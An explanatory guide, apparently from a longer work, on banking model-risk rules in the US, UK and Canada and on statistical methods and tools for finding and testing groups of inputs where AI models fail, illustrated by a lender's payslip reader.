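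Both companies benefit from alarming numbers. The surveys also covered only applications and general use, and an organisation could have a perfect list of its applications without knowing which models they contain or what feeds each one. The share of organisations with a complete dependency graph is therefore probably lower than 38%, but these surveys can't show how much lower.

### What bank supervisors expect

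Banks have the most developed rules on this because they were using statistical models to set prices and estimate losses long before the current wave of AI. In the United States, the main text for 15 years was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the revised guidance described earlier. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the changes include a narrower definition of "model" and a new size threshold. The guidance is now aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

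The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes an effective inventory as one with enough information to manage model risk at "the individual and aggregate levels". Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but according to a footnote, they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe or unsound practices. A bank that does not know how its models connect could therefore still face supervisory action.

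SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence. Half a year later, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework that covers both, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses the new official name that a recent executive order gave AI. The framework is written for the OCC's examiners. It creates no expectations or requirements for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

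The OCC's framework sensibly suggests rating a system by the consequences of failure, its freedom to act and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can move money may deserve more attention than an advanced model that drafts internal documents. However, the OCC says it is "not inferring any requirement to aggregate SI risk" (SI stands for super intelligence).

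The British and Canadian rules do not separate older models from newer ones in this way. According to its web page, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023), the set of British principles already mentioned, is the current version and applies regardless of technology. Canada's E-23 covers AI models and has no exclusion for generative ones. *New E-23 Model Risk Management Guidelines* (Austin and Ariganello, 2026) explains that OSFI released E-23 in September 2025 to replace a 2017 version that applied to deposit-taking institutions.

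| Rules | Status | Who they are for | Generative and agentic AI | Connections between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Issued April 2026; not enforceable in itself | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Excluded | Assess risk individually and in aggregate |
| US, OCC framework | Issued November 2026; sets no requirements for banks | OCC examiners | Main subject | One possible factor in rating each use; no requirement to aggregate |
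| UK, SS1/23 | In effect since May 2024 | Banks, building societies and some investment firms with approval to use their own models for capital requirements | Not excluded | Firm-wide inventory to identify direct and indirect links; reports to the board on significant aggregate risks |
| Canada, E-23 | Takes effect 1 May 2027 | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers | Not excluded | Dependencies and data sources recorded in the inventory |

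A small lender like the one in the example would probably fall below the American threshold and outside the British scope, but it can still use the method.

### The gap in the American rules

Suppose a large American bank uses one language model to read payslips, answer customers and summarise complaints. SR 26-2 excludes all three uses. Under the OCC framework, an examiner may look at each of them, but the bank has no duty to work out what would happen if the model failed in all three at once.

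The gap is narrower than it first appears, because SR 26-2 treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk. A bank that checks a conventional risk model should therefore also look at where the income figures come from, even if a language model produced them. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC framework also mentions complete inventories, interdependencies and the reporting of concentrations as things a bank *may* consider. The gap is widest where generative systems feed one another, or share a base model, and no conventional model downstream brings them within the guidance.

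The reason to close it is that separate assessments can't reveal a shared weakness. Each of the bank's three uses might look tolerable alone, even though the bank as a whole relies heavily on one supplier. There is also political pressure. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal agencies excluded agentic AI from their guidance in 2026, and that state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) found that banking regulators were already increasing their efforts to contain AI risks.

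Others think new rules would be premature or unnecessary. Stanley (2026) writes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators have signalled that generative AI is changing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but that banks still have to face the risks. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have usable tools without new rules. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter oversight of low-risk uses.

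Another objection is technical, since there is no agreed way to add model risks together. When the Federal Reserve asked some banks to analyse the interactions among their models, the banks tried using machine learning, and regulators were uneasy about that too, according to the Risk.net article *Banks warned off machine learning for model risk*. A rule requiring a single figure for combined risk might produce figures that nobody could defend.

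This objection is a good reason not to require a total, but it doesn't count against requiring a map. A bank can record which systems use the same language model, and where each system's output goes, without estimating the combined risk. Canada's rules already come close to this. An American version that covered generative systems would require some clerical work and a few awkward conversations with vendors, but that seems worthwhile if banks then know which systems to check when a shared model changes.

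## Testing groups of inputs chosen in advance

The lender's staff have decided to test the document reader first. Next they have to choose which kinds of payslip (slices) to test it on, collect enough examples of each, and set a pass mark for each. A simple calculation often shows that a test set is too small to tell whether the reader meets the pass mark.

### Choosing the slices

One way to begin is to ask where a mistake would do the most harm. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) compares several uses of risk scores in hospitals. A patient whose sepsis goes undetected can die within hours, so for sepsis alarms the paper proposes comparing groups of patients by the share of cases missed, at a fixed rate of alarms. A false alarm from a score that predicts death in hospital can also do harm, for instance by prompting doctors to discuss the aims of treatment with a family too early.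 The lender should likewise count overstated and understated incomes separately, because an overstated income can lead to an unaffordable loan and an understated one to an unfair refusal.

People who know the work can often name the inputs that a model is likely to get wrong. Radiologists know that an X-ray taken from front to back magnifies the heart's outline. The model that Bissoto and colleagues trained caught 46% of enlarged hearts in these images, compared with 59% in images taken from back to front. The lender could ask the staff who used to read payslips by hand which ones were difficult, and look through complaints and corrections for past mistakes.

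Protected characteristics such as sex, race and age belong on the list because unequal treatment matters in itself, whatever causes it. But they may not explain a failure. Bissoto and colleagues note that differences between men and women in chest X-ray results often come from something else, such as the tubes and lines visible in the image. Developers often leave these slices out of their reports. A review that Bissoto and colleagues cite found that fewer than 4% of AI medical devices approved in the United States came with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% with results by age.

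The source of the data can matter too. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) advises developers to cover different laboratories and slide scanners. For the lender, the equivalents are different payroll programs, and phone photographs as well as PDF files.

Some failures appear only in inputs that combine two properties, so the list should include combinations. This makes it grow quickly, since ten yes-or-no properties give 20 slices defined by one property and 180 defined by two. Many will be tiny. If two unrelated properties each apply to 5% of payslips, a test set of 2,000 will contain about five with both. *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), lets the user set a minimum group size and a maximum number of properties to combine.

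### Finding the members of a slice

Someone has to label the lender's irregular payslips, because nothing in the data marks them yet. In schema completion, an expert lists the subclasses that matter and labels every test example by subclass. A radiologist used this method to find the subtle hip fractures that a model tended to miss. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that only the test set needs the extra labels, and that a professional body could agree on a standard list of subclasses. But labelling every subclass that might matter can take too long to be practical.

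Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, use a language model to do the labelling, which they call semantic slicing. The user of their tool, SemSlicer, writes a criterion, such as "Muslim" for a collection of online comments. The tool turns it into a yes-or-no question, and a person or a language model can improve the wording. The tool can then pick eight varied examples from the data and have a strong model answer the question for each. A smaller, cheaper model uses the question and the eight answered examples to label every text in the collection yes or no.

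A keyword search is simpler but can miss most of a slice. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for the word "location" found only 5.9% of the reviews about location. A longer search pattern, which the researchers wrote after inspecting 30% of those reviews, found 65%.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices with reference labels and scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of tagged texts that belong in the slice) and recall (the share of the slice that gets tagged). The best automatic set-up averaged 71.6%, ranging from 97% for book reviews to 30% for comments about men. The best average was 75.9% when a person helped write the question. The researchers also inspected 40 texts that SemSlicer had supposedly tagged wrongly and judged that 24 did belong, so some of the apparent mistakes were errors in the reference labels.

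Tagging 6,000 comments for one slice took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.70, or $9.56 with a person's help. The researchers estimated that crowdworkers would have cost $432. The language models they used are now old, so a current model would probably do better.

Despite its mistakes, SemSlicer identified all seven slices on which the models under test did significantly worse than average, with one false alarm. Rough tags can be good enough because they usually shrink an accuracy gap without removing it. If a quarter of the payslips tagged as irregular were really ordinary, the reader's accuracy on the tagged group would be 0.75 × 68.5% + 0.25 × 98.5% = 76%, which is still alarming. But a gap of three or four points could easily disappear. The measured accuracy would also be too high if the tagger missed the payslips that the reader most often misreads.

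People may need to revise the criterion for a slice after seeing which inputs it selects. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender, got many that only contained gendered pronouns, and realised they were actually interested in imbalances of power. Making such revisions on examples outside the test set is safer, because it keeps people from adjusting a slice until it gives a striking result.

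### How many cases a slice needs

Suppose that the lender draws 2,000 payslips at random and the staff record the correct income for each. About 100 will be irregular. If the reader scores 68.5% on them, another 100 would probably give a somewhat different score. For an accuracy *a* measured on *n* cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n),

which here is 1.96 × √(0.685 × 0.315/100), or about 9 points. The reader's true accuracy on irregular payslips is therefore likely to lie between 59% and 78%.

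This is precise enough to show that something is badly wrong, but not to show whether a repair has gained five points. Narrowing the margin to 3 points takes 1.96² × 0.685 × 0.315/0.03², or about 920 irregular payslips. A random sample would need about 18,400 payslips to include that many. At two minutes each, labelling them would take more than 600 hours, compared with about 31 hours if the lender samples irregular payslips directly. The lender still has to find the irregular payslips, and semantic slicing can help.

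Direct sampling over-represents irregular payslips, so the staff can't simply pool the results. If they combined the 1,900 ordinary payslips from the random sample with 920 irregular ones, the reader would appear to be 89% accurate overall. To get the real figure of 97%, they have to weight its accuracy on ordinary payslips by 95% and its accuracy on irregular ones by 5%.

Some metrics are calculated from only part of a slice, so their *n* is smaller than the slice itself. If a slice of 1,000 applicants includes only ten fraudsters, the lender has ten cases from which to estimate how much fraud its model misses.

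Statisticians can improve estimates of a model's performance on very small groups by estimating all the groups together, so that each estimate also uses data from the others. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. *SureMap* (2024), a related method, improved on simpler estimates most where data were scarce. These methods are risky for finding blind spots, because the estimate for a group on which the model behaves unusually may be too close to the estimates for the other groups.

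The formula for the margin fails when the reader makes no mistakes, because *a*(1 − *a*) is then zero and so is the margin. The rule of three covers this case. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 payslips without an error, the failure rate could still be about 1%.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean results, so Kaur argues that claims of safety against very rare harms must rest on other evidence. The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those in real use. Testing 300 payslips from one employer, all in the same format, gives the lender little evidence about other employers' payslips.

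### Testing many slices at once

Suppose the reader were equally good on all 200 slices and the staff tested each at the 5% level, so a slice no worse than the rest would still raise an alarm 5% of the time. The staff would expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms. With *m* independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^m. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) puts this chance at over 64% for 20 tests and over 99% for 100.

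The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so the threshold for each of the 200 slices is 0.025%. In simulations for *Statistical Validation of Computer Models* (2026), the chance of at least one false alarm rose from 8.7% to 24.2% as the researchers divided the inputs more finely. With the correction, it stayed between 3.8% and 6%.

The price is that more real failures go unnoticed. Take a slice of 100 payslips on which the reader's true error rate is 10%, compared with 3% overall. If this were the only slice under test, seven errors would raise an alarm, and the reader would make at least seven 88% of the time. With the correction for 200 slices, an alarm takes 11 errors, and the reader makes that many only 42% of the time. (Errors come in whole numbers, so the false-alarm rate at seven errors is actually about 3%.)

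The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. For each slice, the staff calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if the slice were no worse than the rest. They rank the slices from the lowest p-value to the highest and find the last one whose p-value is no more than *k*/200 × 5%, where *k* is its rank. They then report that slice and every slice ranked before it. The threshold for the tenth slice is 0.25%, ten times the Bonferroni threshold. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the procedure for people who run many tests and want to report which results are significant.

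The lender should probably use the more lenient procedure and check each alarm on fresh payslips, because a missed failure goes on harming applicants, while a false alarm wastes only a few hours of labelling. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested such a two-stage check on a language model. They fixed the list of slices before looking at any errors, picked out suspicious slices on one part of the data, and confirmed a slice only if the rest of the data showed a gap of at least ten points in the same direction. In simulations with no real gaps, when Benjamini–Hochberg was used to pick the slices, the second stage cut the chance of any false report from about 5–7% to about 1.5%. The researchers' own method of picking slices produced more false reports than that.

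Their method also missed many real gaps, because the test sets had only 115 to 160 questions. In simulations of that size, it confirmed a real ten-point gap less than 4% of the time. It caught a gap 80% of the time only when the gap was about 36 to 47 points, depending on the test set.

Roy and colleagues write that a test may find no gap because none exists, because it examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small. They suggest judging each result against its minimum detectable effect, roughly the smallest gap the test could reliably find. If that figure is 30 points, a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a large gap.

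### Wrong labels

All of this assumes the recorded answers are right. Suppose the reader is really 98.5% accurate on every kind of payslip, but the person recording the correct incomes gets 10% of the irregular ones wrong. The reader's measured accuracy on irregular payslips will be about 0.9 × 98.5%, or 89%, and the lender will find a gap in accuracy that doesn't exist.

Now suppose that the reader's accuracy is the real 68.5%, and the person saves time by glancing at each answer and approving it if it looks plausible. The reader makes 63 mistakes in every 200 irregular payslips. If the person approves 40 of those mistakes, measured accuracy is again about 89%, which hides most of a serious gap.

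Small groups are especially sensitive to bad labels. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) reversed up to 30% of test labels at random, left the models unchanged, and measured calibration error, the mismatch between a model's predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. In every dataset, calibration error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. Real label errors can also be more common in one group than in another. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) estimated label-error rates of 13.9% and 27.2% for two groups in the same image collection.

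Automated checks can help find the cause of a gap, but they can fail without warning. Roy and colleagues built one to distinguish label errors from faults in the model. It was right in all 144 controlled cases on synthetic data, but when they gave it the wrong features, it identified none of 48 model faults. The lender would do better to have two people read each payslip separately, without seeing the automated reader's answer, and a third settle any disagreement. Homeyer and colleagues also recommend several annotators, preferably from different institutions.

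### Setting a pass mark

The pass mark for a slice should depend on what its errors cost. The lender could decide how much harm it will tolerate per application and calculate

highest allowed error rate = tolerable cost per application / cost of one error.

Suppose that it will tolerate an average of £2 of harm per application, that misreading an ordinary payslip does £40 of harm on average, and that misreading an irregular one does £100, because the mistake is more likely to change the decision. The limits on the error rate are then 5% for ordinary payslips and 2% for irregular ones. The stricter limit should apply to irregular payslips even though they are harder to read, because the difficulty does not reduce the harm to the applicant. If the reader can't meet that limit, staff may have to read those payslips themselves. The amounts are debatable, and it is better to debate them before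 anyone sees the results.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) requires the measured error rate plus its margin of error to be below the limit. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation method had no failures in 20 cases, so its true failure rate could still have been as high as 13.9%. It passed because the researchers had set the limit at 20%. By the same rule, the lender's 100 irregular payslips are too few for any reader to pass. Even if a reader made no errors, its true error rate could be as high as 3%, and the limit is 2%. The test needs at least 150 payslips.

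If a model produces a score, the pass mark should apply to its results at the cut-off used in practice. Sutariya and Petersen found no significant difference in AUC between racial groups for a chest X-ray model's "no finding" label. But at a shared cut-off, the model wrongly cleared patients in some groups significantly more often than in others.

### The test report

The main part of the report is a table with a row for every slice tested, including those that passed. Part of the lender's table might look like this.

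| Slice | Reason for choosing it | Cases | Errors | Error rate (95% interval) | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payslips | Most applicants | 1,900 | 29 | 1.5% (1.1–2.2%) | 5% | Pass |
| Irregular payslips | Complaints; high cost of errors | 920 | 290 | 31.5% (28.6–34.6%) | 2% | Fail |
| Payslips in Welsh | Staff suggestion | 12 | 0 | 0% (0–24%) | 5% | Too few cases |

The last row needs its own result, because "pass" would be false and "fail" would be unfair. The report should also give the model's version and cut-off, the date, the correction for multiple tests, and any change to the plan after testing began. Homeyer and colleagues also recommend reporting where the examples came from, who labelled them, how often the labellers disagreed, and which examples the testers rejected and why. They advise using a test set only once, on the finished model, because developers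 who keep adjusting a model to the same examples will get a score that is too high.

Even a careful report covers only the slices that somebody thought of. If nobody at the lender had thought of people with several jobs, the table would have had no row for the irregular payslips. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues criticize schema completion for the same limitation, and add that new treatments or diseases can make a good list obsolete. Even a long list can leave failures unexplained. Two of the groups of X-rays that Bissoto and colleagues found by algorithm had similar recorded attributes but differed by six points in accuracy.

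## Searching for failure regions nobody has named

Searching the reader's mistakes might have turned up the irregular payslips without anyone choosing them in advance. Slice discovery automates such a search. It needs the model's answers, labelled examples that the model did not train on, and a way to judge which examples belong together. Someone then has to work out what the examples in each slice have in common and whether the model really fails on inputs of that kind.

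### Two conditions

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define the problem for a trained model *f*, labelled examples (*x*, *y*) and a loss ℓ, which is higher the worse the model's answer. A search should return slices *S* for which

E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | S] > E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] + ε,

which means that the expected loss inside the slice exceeds the overall average by more than a margin ε. Each slice should also be as coherent as possible. If a misread payslip has a loss of 1 and a correct reading has a loss of 0, the expected loss is the error rate. Irregular payslips have an error rate of 31.5%, compared with 3% overall, so they qualify for any margin below 28.5 points. The examples have to be held out because a large model makes few mistakes on its own training data.

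Either condition is easy to meet without the other. The set of all misread payslips has an error rate of 100% but no uniting concept. The payslips from one large employer form a coherent group, but the payslip reader may handle them well. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) clustered records by similarity alone, and the model it tested did about as well on the clusters as on everything else.

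The loss is easy to calculate, but there is no agreed measure of coherence. The main methods differ mostly in what they use in place of one.

### Combinations of columns

In a table, a slice can be defined by a combination of column values, such as "occupation = professional and sex = male", which also describes it. Chung and colleagues' tool, Slice Finder, searches for such combinations. In one of their examples, a model predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average log loss was 0.35 overall but 0.56 for people with doctorates, on a scale where perfect predictions score 0 and answering "50%" every time scores 0.69.

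Slice Finder measures each gap by its effect size,

φ = √2 × (mean loss inside − mean loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside).

By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For the lender's irregular payslips, it would be 0.88. The tool also runs a significance test, since a large gap in a small slice may be due to chance.

Ten yes-or-no columns allow 59,048 combinations of conditions. Slice Finder first tests single conditions and reports those with a large, statistically significant performance gap. It then adds a second condition to those it didn't report, and so on. This order favours broad slices with short descriptions. The number of tests isn't known in advance, so Slice Finder controls false alarms with a budget: each test uses some of it and each discovery adds to it.

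However, the search doesn't look inside a slice it has already reported. *Looking for Trouble*, by Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, analysed COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its false-positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but were classed as likely to, was 8.8% overall and 15.0% for African-American men. Within this group, the rate was 9.7% for those with no prior offences, but 30.8% for those aged 25 to 45 with more than three. A search that stopped at African-American men would miss this variation. The researchers' tool, DivExplorer, therefore checks every combination of attribute values that covers more than a chosen share of the data.

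Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, rank slices by a score that trades error against size:

score = α × (error rate in slice / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (all rows / rows in slice − 1).

Adding a condition to a slice cannot increase its size or total error. SliceLine uses this to rule out whole branches of the search without examining them, while still guaranteeing that it finds the highest-scoring slices. It reports only slices with positive scores, which depend on α, the weight given to error rather than size. At α = 0.5 no slice can score above zero, because it would need more errors than the whole dataset contains. Irregular payslips have 10.5 times the average error rate and make up a twentieth of the total, so their score is 9.5α − 19(1 − α), and SliceLine can report them only if α is above two-thirds.

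SliceLine does not correct for the number of slices it examines. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely because the slices are usually large and people inspect the results. This is less reassuring for slices of 32 rows, the smallest size the tool allows by default. If a model has a 3% error rate everywhere, about 25 of every 10,000 slices of that size will contain five or more errors by chance, and a ranking by error will put those slices near the top.

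A bigger limitation for the lender is that its database has no column for irregular payslips. At best, a search would find a proxy for them, such as the name of an employer whose staff work shifts.

### Clusters in an embedding

Images, sound and free text don't come in columns, so searches usually use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network calculates for each input so that similar inputs get similar numbers. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses networks trained on images paired with text, which give a picture of a snowy street and the words "snowy street" similar embeddings.

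Their tool, also called Domino, sorts the examples into groups, using the embedding *z*, the correct label *y* and the model's prediction ŷ. An example is more likely to belong to group *j* the larger the product

P(j) × P(z | j) × [P(y | j) × P(ŷ | j)]^γ.

The second factor groups similar inputs. The part in square brackets groups examples with the same kind of mistake, such as false alarms, and γ sets its weight. At γ = 0 the method is ordinary clustering, which ignores errors. Domino then compares each group's average embedding with thousands of candidate phrases and returns the best match as a description. It needs only the model's answers, so customers can use it on a product they bought.

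To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 problems with known answers from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, they caused a failure by making a subgroup rare in the training data, correlating a feature with the label or corrupting some of the subgroup's labels. For some problems, they simulated a model's errors instead of training a model. Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first described the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure. But for photographs with spurious correlations, the much cruder method of grouping examples by correct label and prediction located the slices better.

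Precision also depended on the choice of embedding. On photographs, it was nearly 15 points lower with the tested model's own activations than with general-purpose embeddings. If a model has never learned to tell two kinds of payslip apart, its activations are unlikely to separate them. The difference was much smaller for spurious correlations, probably because a model that relies on a chest drain must represent the drain somehow.

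The benchmark scores tools generously, because it compares the planted slice with whichever returned slice matches it best, whereas a real user doesn't know which one to look at. Yu and colleagues add that the benchmark depends on attributes that were already labelled, so it can't show how well a tool finds kinds of failure that nobody has recorded.

### Errors with a shared cause

Two photographs can look alike and be misclassified for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore call a slice coherent if its errors are "wrong for the same reason", and look for the reason in the training data. They estimate the influence of a training example *z*′ on a test example *z* as

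I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

∇L is the gradient, which measures how the loss on an example would change with a slight change in each model parameter, and *H* describes how the gradient itself changes. The result approximates how much the loss on *z* would change if the developers removed *z*′ and retrained the model. Each test example has a list of these influences, one for every training example. The InfEmbed method compresses each list, typically to 100 numbers, and clusters the test examples by their compressed lists. One version keeps splitting clusters until it finds slices below a chosen accuracy and above a chosen size, or until the clusters are too small.

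They tried this version on a standard image classifier that was 69% accurate on 5,000 test photographs. The method returned 25 slices containing 954 photographs in total, on which the classifier was 34.9% accurate. One slice mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. The training images that contributed most to these errors all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. The errors therefore had a plausible common cause, but someone looking only at the test photographs would have struggled to describe the slice.

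In a collection of news articles, another slice contained 139 items, mostly labelled "science/technology", that the model usually called "business", giving it a measured accuracy of 3% on the slice. Many of the articles were about technology companies' products and profits, so the labels may have been wrong rather than the model. It is worth checking the labels in a discovered slice before concluding that the model is wrong.

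InfEmbed needs the model's parameters and training data, so the lender could use it on the income and risk models it built, but probably not on the document reader it bought.

### Dense neighbourhoods

Yu and colleagues measure coherence directly and make it part of the search. Embeddings of real images tend to lie near a curved surface, called a manifold, inside a space with many more dimensions. Two points on different folds of the surface can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. The researchers approximate distance along the surface by linking each example to its nearest neighbours. A slice's manifold compactness is the number of links between its members divided by the number of members.

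Their method, MCSD, gives every example a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and solves

max Σ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, with Σ wᵢ ≤ m,

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if example *i* is linked to example *j* and 0 otherwise, λ sets the importance of coherence, and *m* is the largest slice allowed. The first sum rewards high loss and the second rewards links within the slice. The examples with the highest weights form the slice. To find another, the user removes these examples and runs the search again.

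In a collection of celebrity photographs, a model recognised 76.4% of blond people as blond. MCSD found a slice where the model recognised only 33.8%, and the photographs sampled from that slice were all of men. A second search found women in vintage-style pictures. Since MCSD needs only a loss for each example, it also works for tasks other than classification. When applied to a model that locates pedestrians in street scenes, it found a slice of night-time images.

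MCSD scored highest on manifold compactness in every comparison, as expected, since it maximises that measure. Tests with planted failures give better evidence. The table covers only photographs and shows the percentage of the ten examples placed most firmly in a slice that belonged to the planted failure. The InfEmbed and MCSD papers each compared their own method with Domino.

| Cause of planted failure | InfEmbed | Domino, same study | MCSD | Domino, same study |
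|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare in training data | 65 | 40 | 61 | 53 |
| Spurious correlation | 55 | 45 | 47 | 36 |
| Wrong labels | 67 | 60 | 61 | 52 |

Both newer methods beat Domino, but the table can't show which of them is better. Domino's score on rare slices differs by 13 points between the studies, so the test conditions were evidently not the same.

### Medical images with missing records

Hospitals often have other data alongside an image, such as a written report or a record of how the image was taken. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended Domino to use all three for chest X-rays. They planted three kinds of failure and ran each experiment 100 times with 1,000 training images and 300 test images, 60 of which belonged to the weak group.

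No combination of sources was best in every case. When the weak group consisted of side views that were rare in training, recorded details alone gave a precision of 0.91, compared with 0.62 for images alone. The recorded details state the direction of the view, so using them here is close to looking up the answer. When the failure came from wrong labels, recorded details alone gave only 0.36, and more than half the runs returned no valid slice even though a failure was present. Reports and recorded details together did best there, at 0.74.

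The tool also lists words that are unusually common in the reports or records of misclassified images. For the wrong-label failure, which affected front views, the word was "portable". A radiologist would know that portable machines usually take front views, but a software engineer might discard the word as noise.

Often the records are missing altogether. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) predict the missing attributes from the image itself. Their method, CAPRA, estimates attributes such as the patient's age band or the picture's quality, and corrects its probabilities using a small set of images whose true attributes are known. It can then compare a diagnostic model's accuracy across the predicted groups. On one set of eye photographs, most of the improvement came as the share of images with known attributes rose from 2% to 5%.

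Li and colleagues checked how often the groups predicted by CAPRA agreed with the recorded attribute most closely tied to the model's failures. Agreement was 83% for eye photographs and 82% for skin lesions, compared with 38% and 29% for groups based on image similarity alone. On chest X-rays, CAPRA reached 70.5%, slightly below image similarity and well below the 84% of a method that clusters heatmaps of what influenced each prediction. The researchers also warn that a predicted attribute is not a substitute for the true one.

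CAPRA fills in columns that somebody has already thought of. The lender could label the payroll program on a few hundred payslips and use CAPRA to predict it for the rest. That could reveal a weakness on one program's layout, but it would not lead the lender to check people with several jobs.

### Weaknesses of language models

Inputs to a language model vary so much that similar wording is a poor guide to what they test. For example, two mathematics questions about trains may need quite different skills. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups questions by the skill they require and produces a weakness profile, a list of plain-language descriptions of what the model does badly.

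EvalTree first has a language model describe the skill that each question needs, without mentioning the question's details. It then embeds these descriptions and repeatedly divides them into smaller clusters to build a tree, with the whole test at the root and single questions at the leaves. A language model then summarises each branch, working up from the leaves. On a test of competition mathematics, GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

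The program searches for weaknesses from the root of the tree down, testing whether accuracy on each branch is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a branch only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are also below the threshold. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at arithmetic, the program moves down the tree instead of reporting "algebra". This deals with the problem in the COMPAS example, where a broad description covered groups with very different error rates.

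Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two alternatives. TextDiff uses a language model to describe how the questions a model fails differ from those it succeeds on, and QualEval sorts questions into a single layer of categories. On questions not used to find the weaknesses, the tested model did worst on those matching the weaknesses EvalTree had named. The researchers also simulated results with ten known weaknesses, and EvalTree usually recovered them better than either alternative at its best. Finding 20 weaknesses on the mathematics test cost about 20 times as much in language-model use with TextDiff as with EvalTree, and about eight times as much with QualEval.

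The tests on the branches are not corrected for multiple comparisons, so some reported weaknesses may be chance results. A language model assigns questions to each skill, and errors in those assignments affect both the profile and the evaluation.

A profile can also expose a bad test. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked surprisingly low on a branch described as inclusive and ethical communication. The branch contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer weaker models that complied over stronger ones that refused. The low rank reflected a difference between what voters rewarded and what developers wanted, so more training on "ethical communication" would not have fixed it.

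### What people conclude from a slice

Most of these evaluations only check whether the software returns the right examples. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw the right conclusion from them. They showed 15 computer-science students 60 slices from an object-recognition model. A third came from Domino, a third from PlaneSpot (a tool by Plumb and colleagues), and a third were random samples of the model's errors. The students saw up to 20 photographs at a time and described a group on which they thought the model did badly, such as broccoli on pizza.

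Three students described each slice, which gave 180 descriptions. The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each description, and found at least 15 for 136 of the descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that type of object in general.

| Source of slices | Correct descriptions | Photographs fitting the description, out of 20 |
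|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's improvement over random errors was statistically significant. The two tools' slices looked equally coherent, but one tool's slices led to correct descriptions more often than the other's. Within the tools' slices, the number of photographs that fitted a description was almost uncorrelated with whether the description was correct. Even when at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, only 60% of the descriptions were correct, about the same as for the two tools overall. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the tools' slices.

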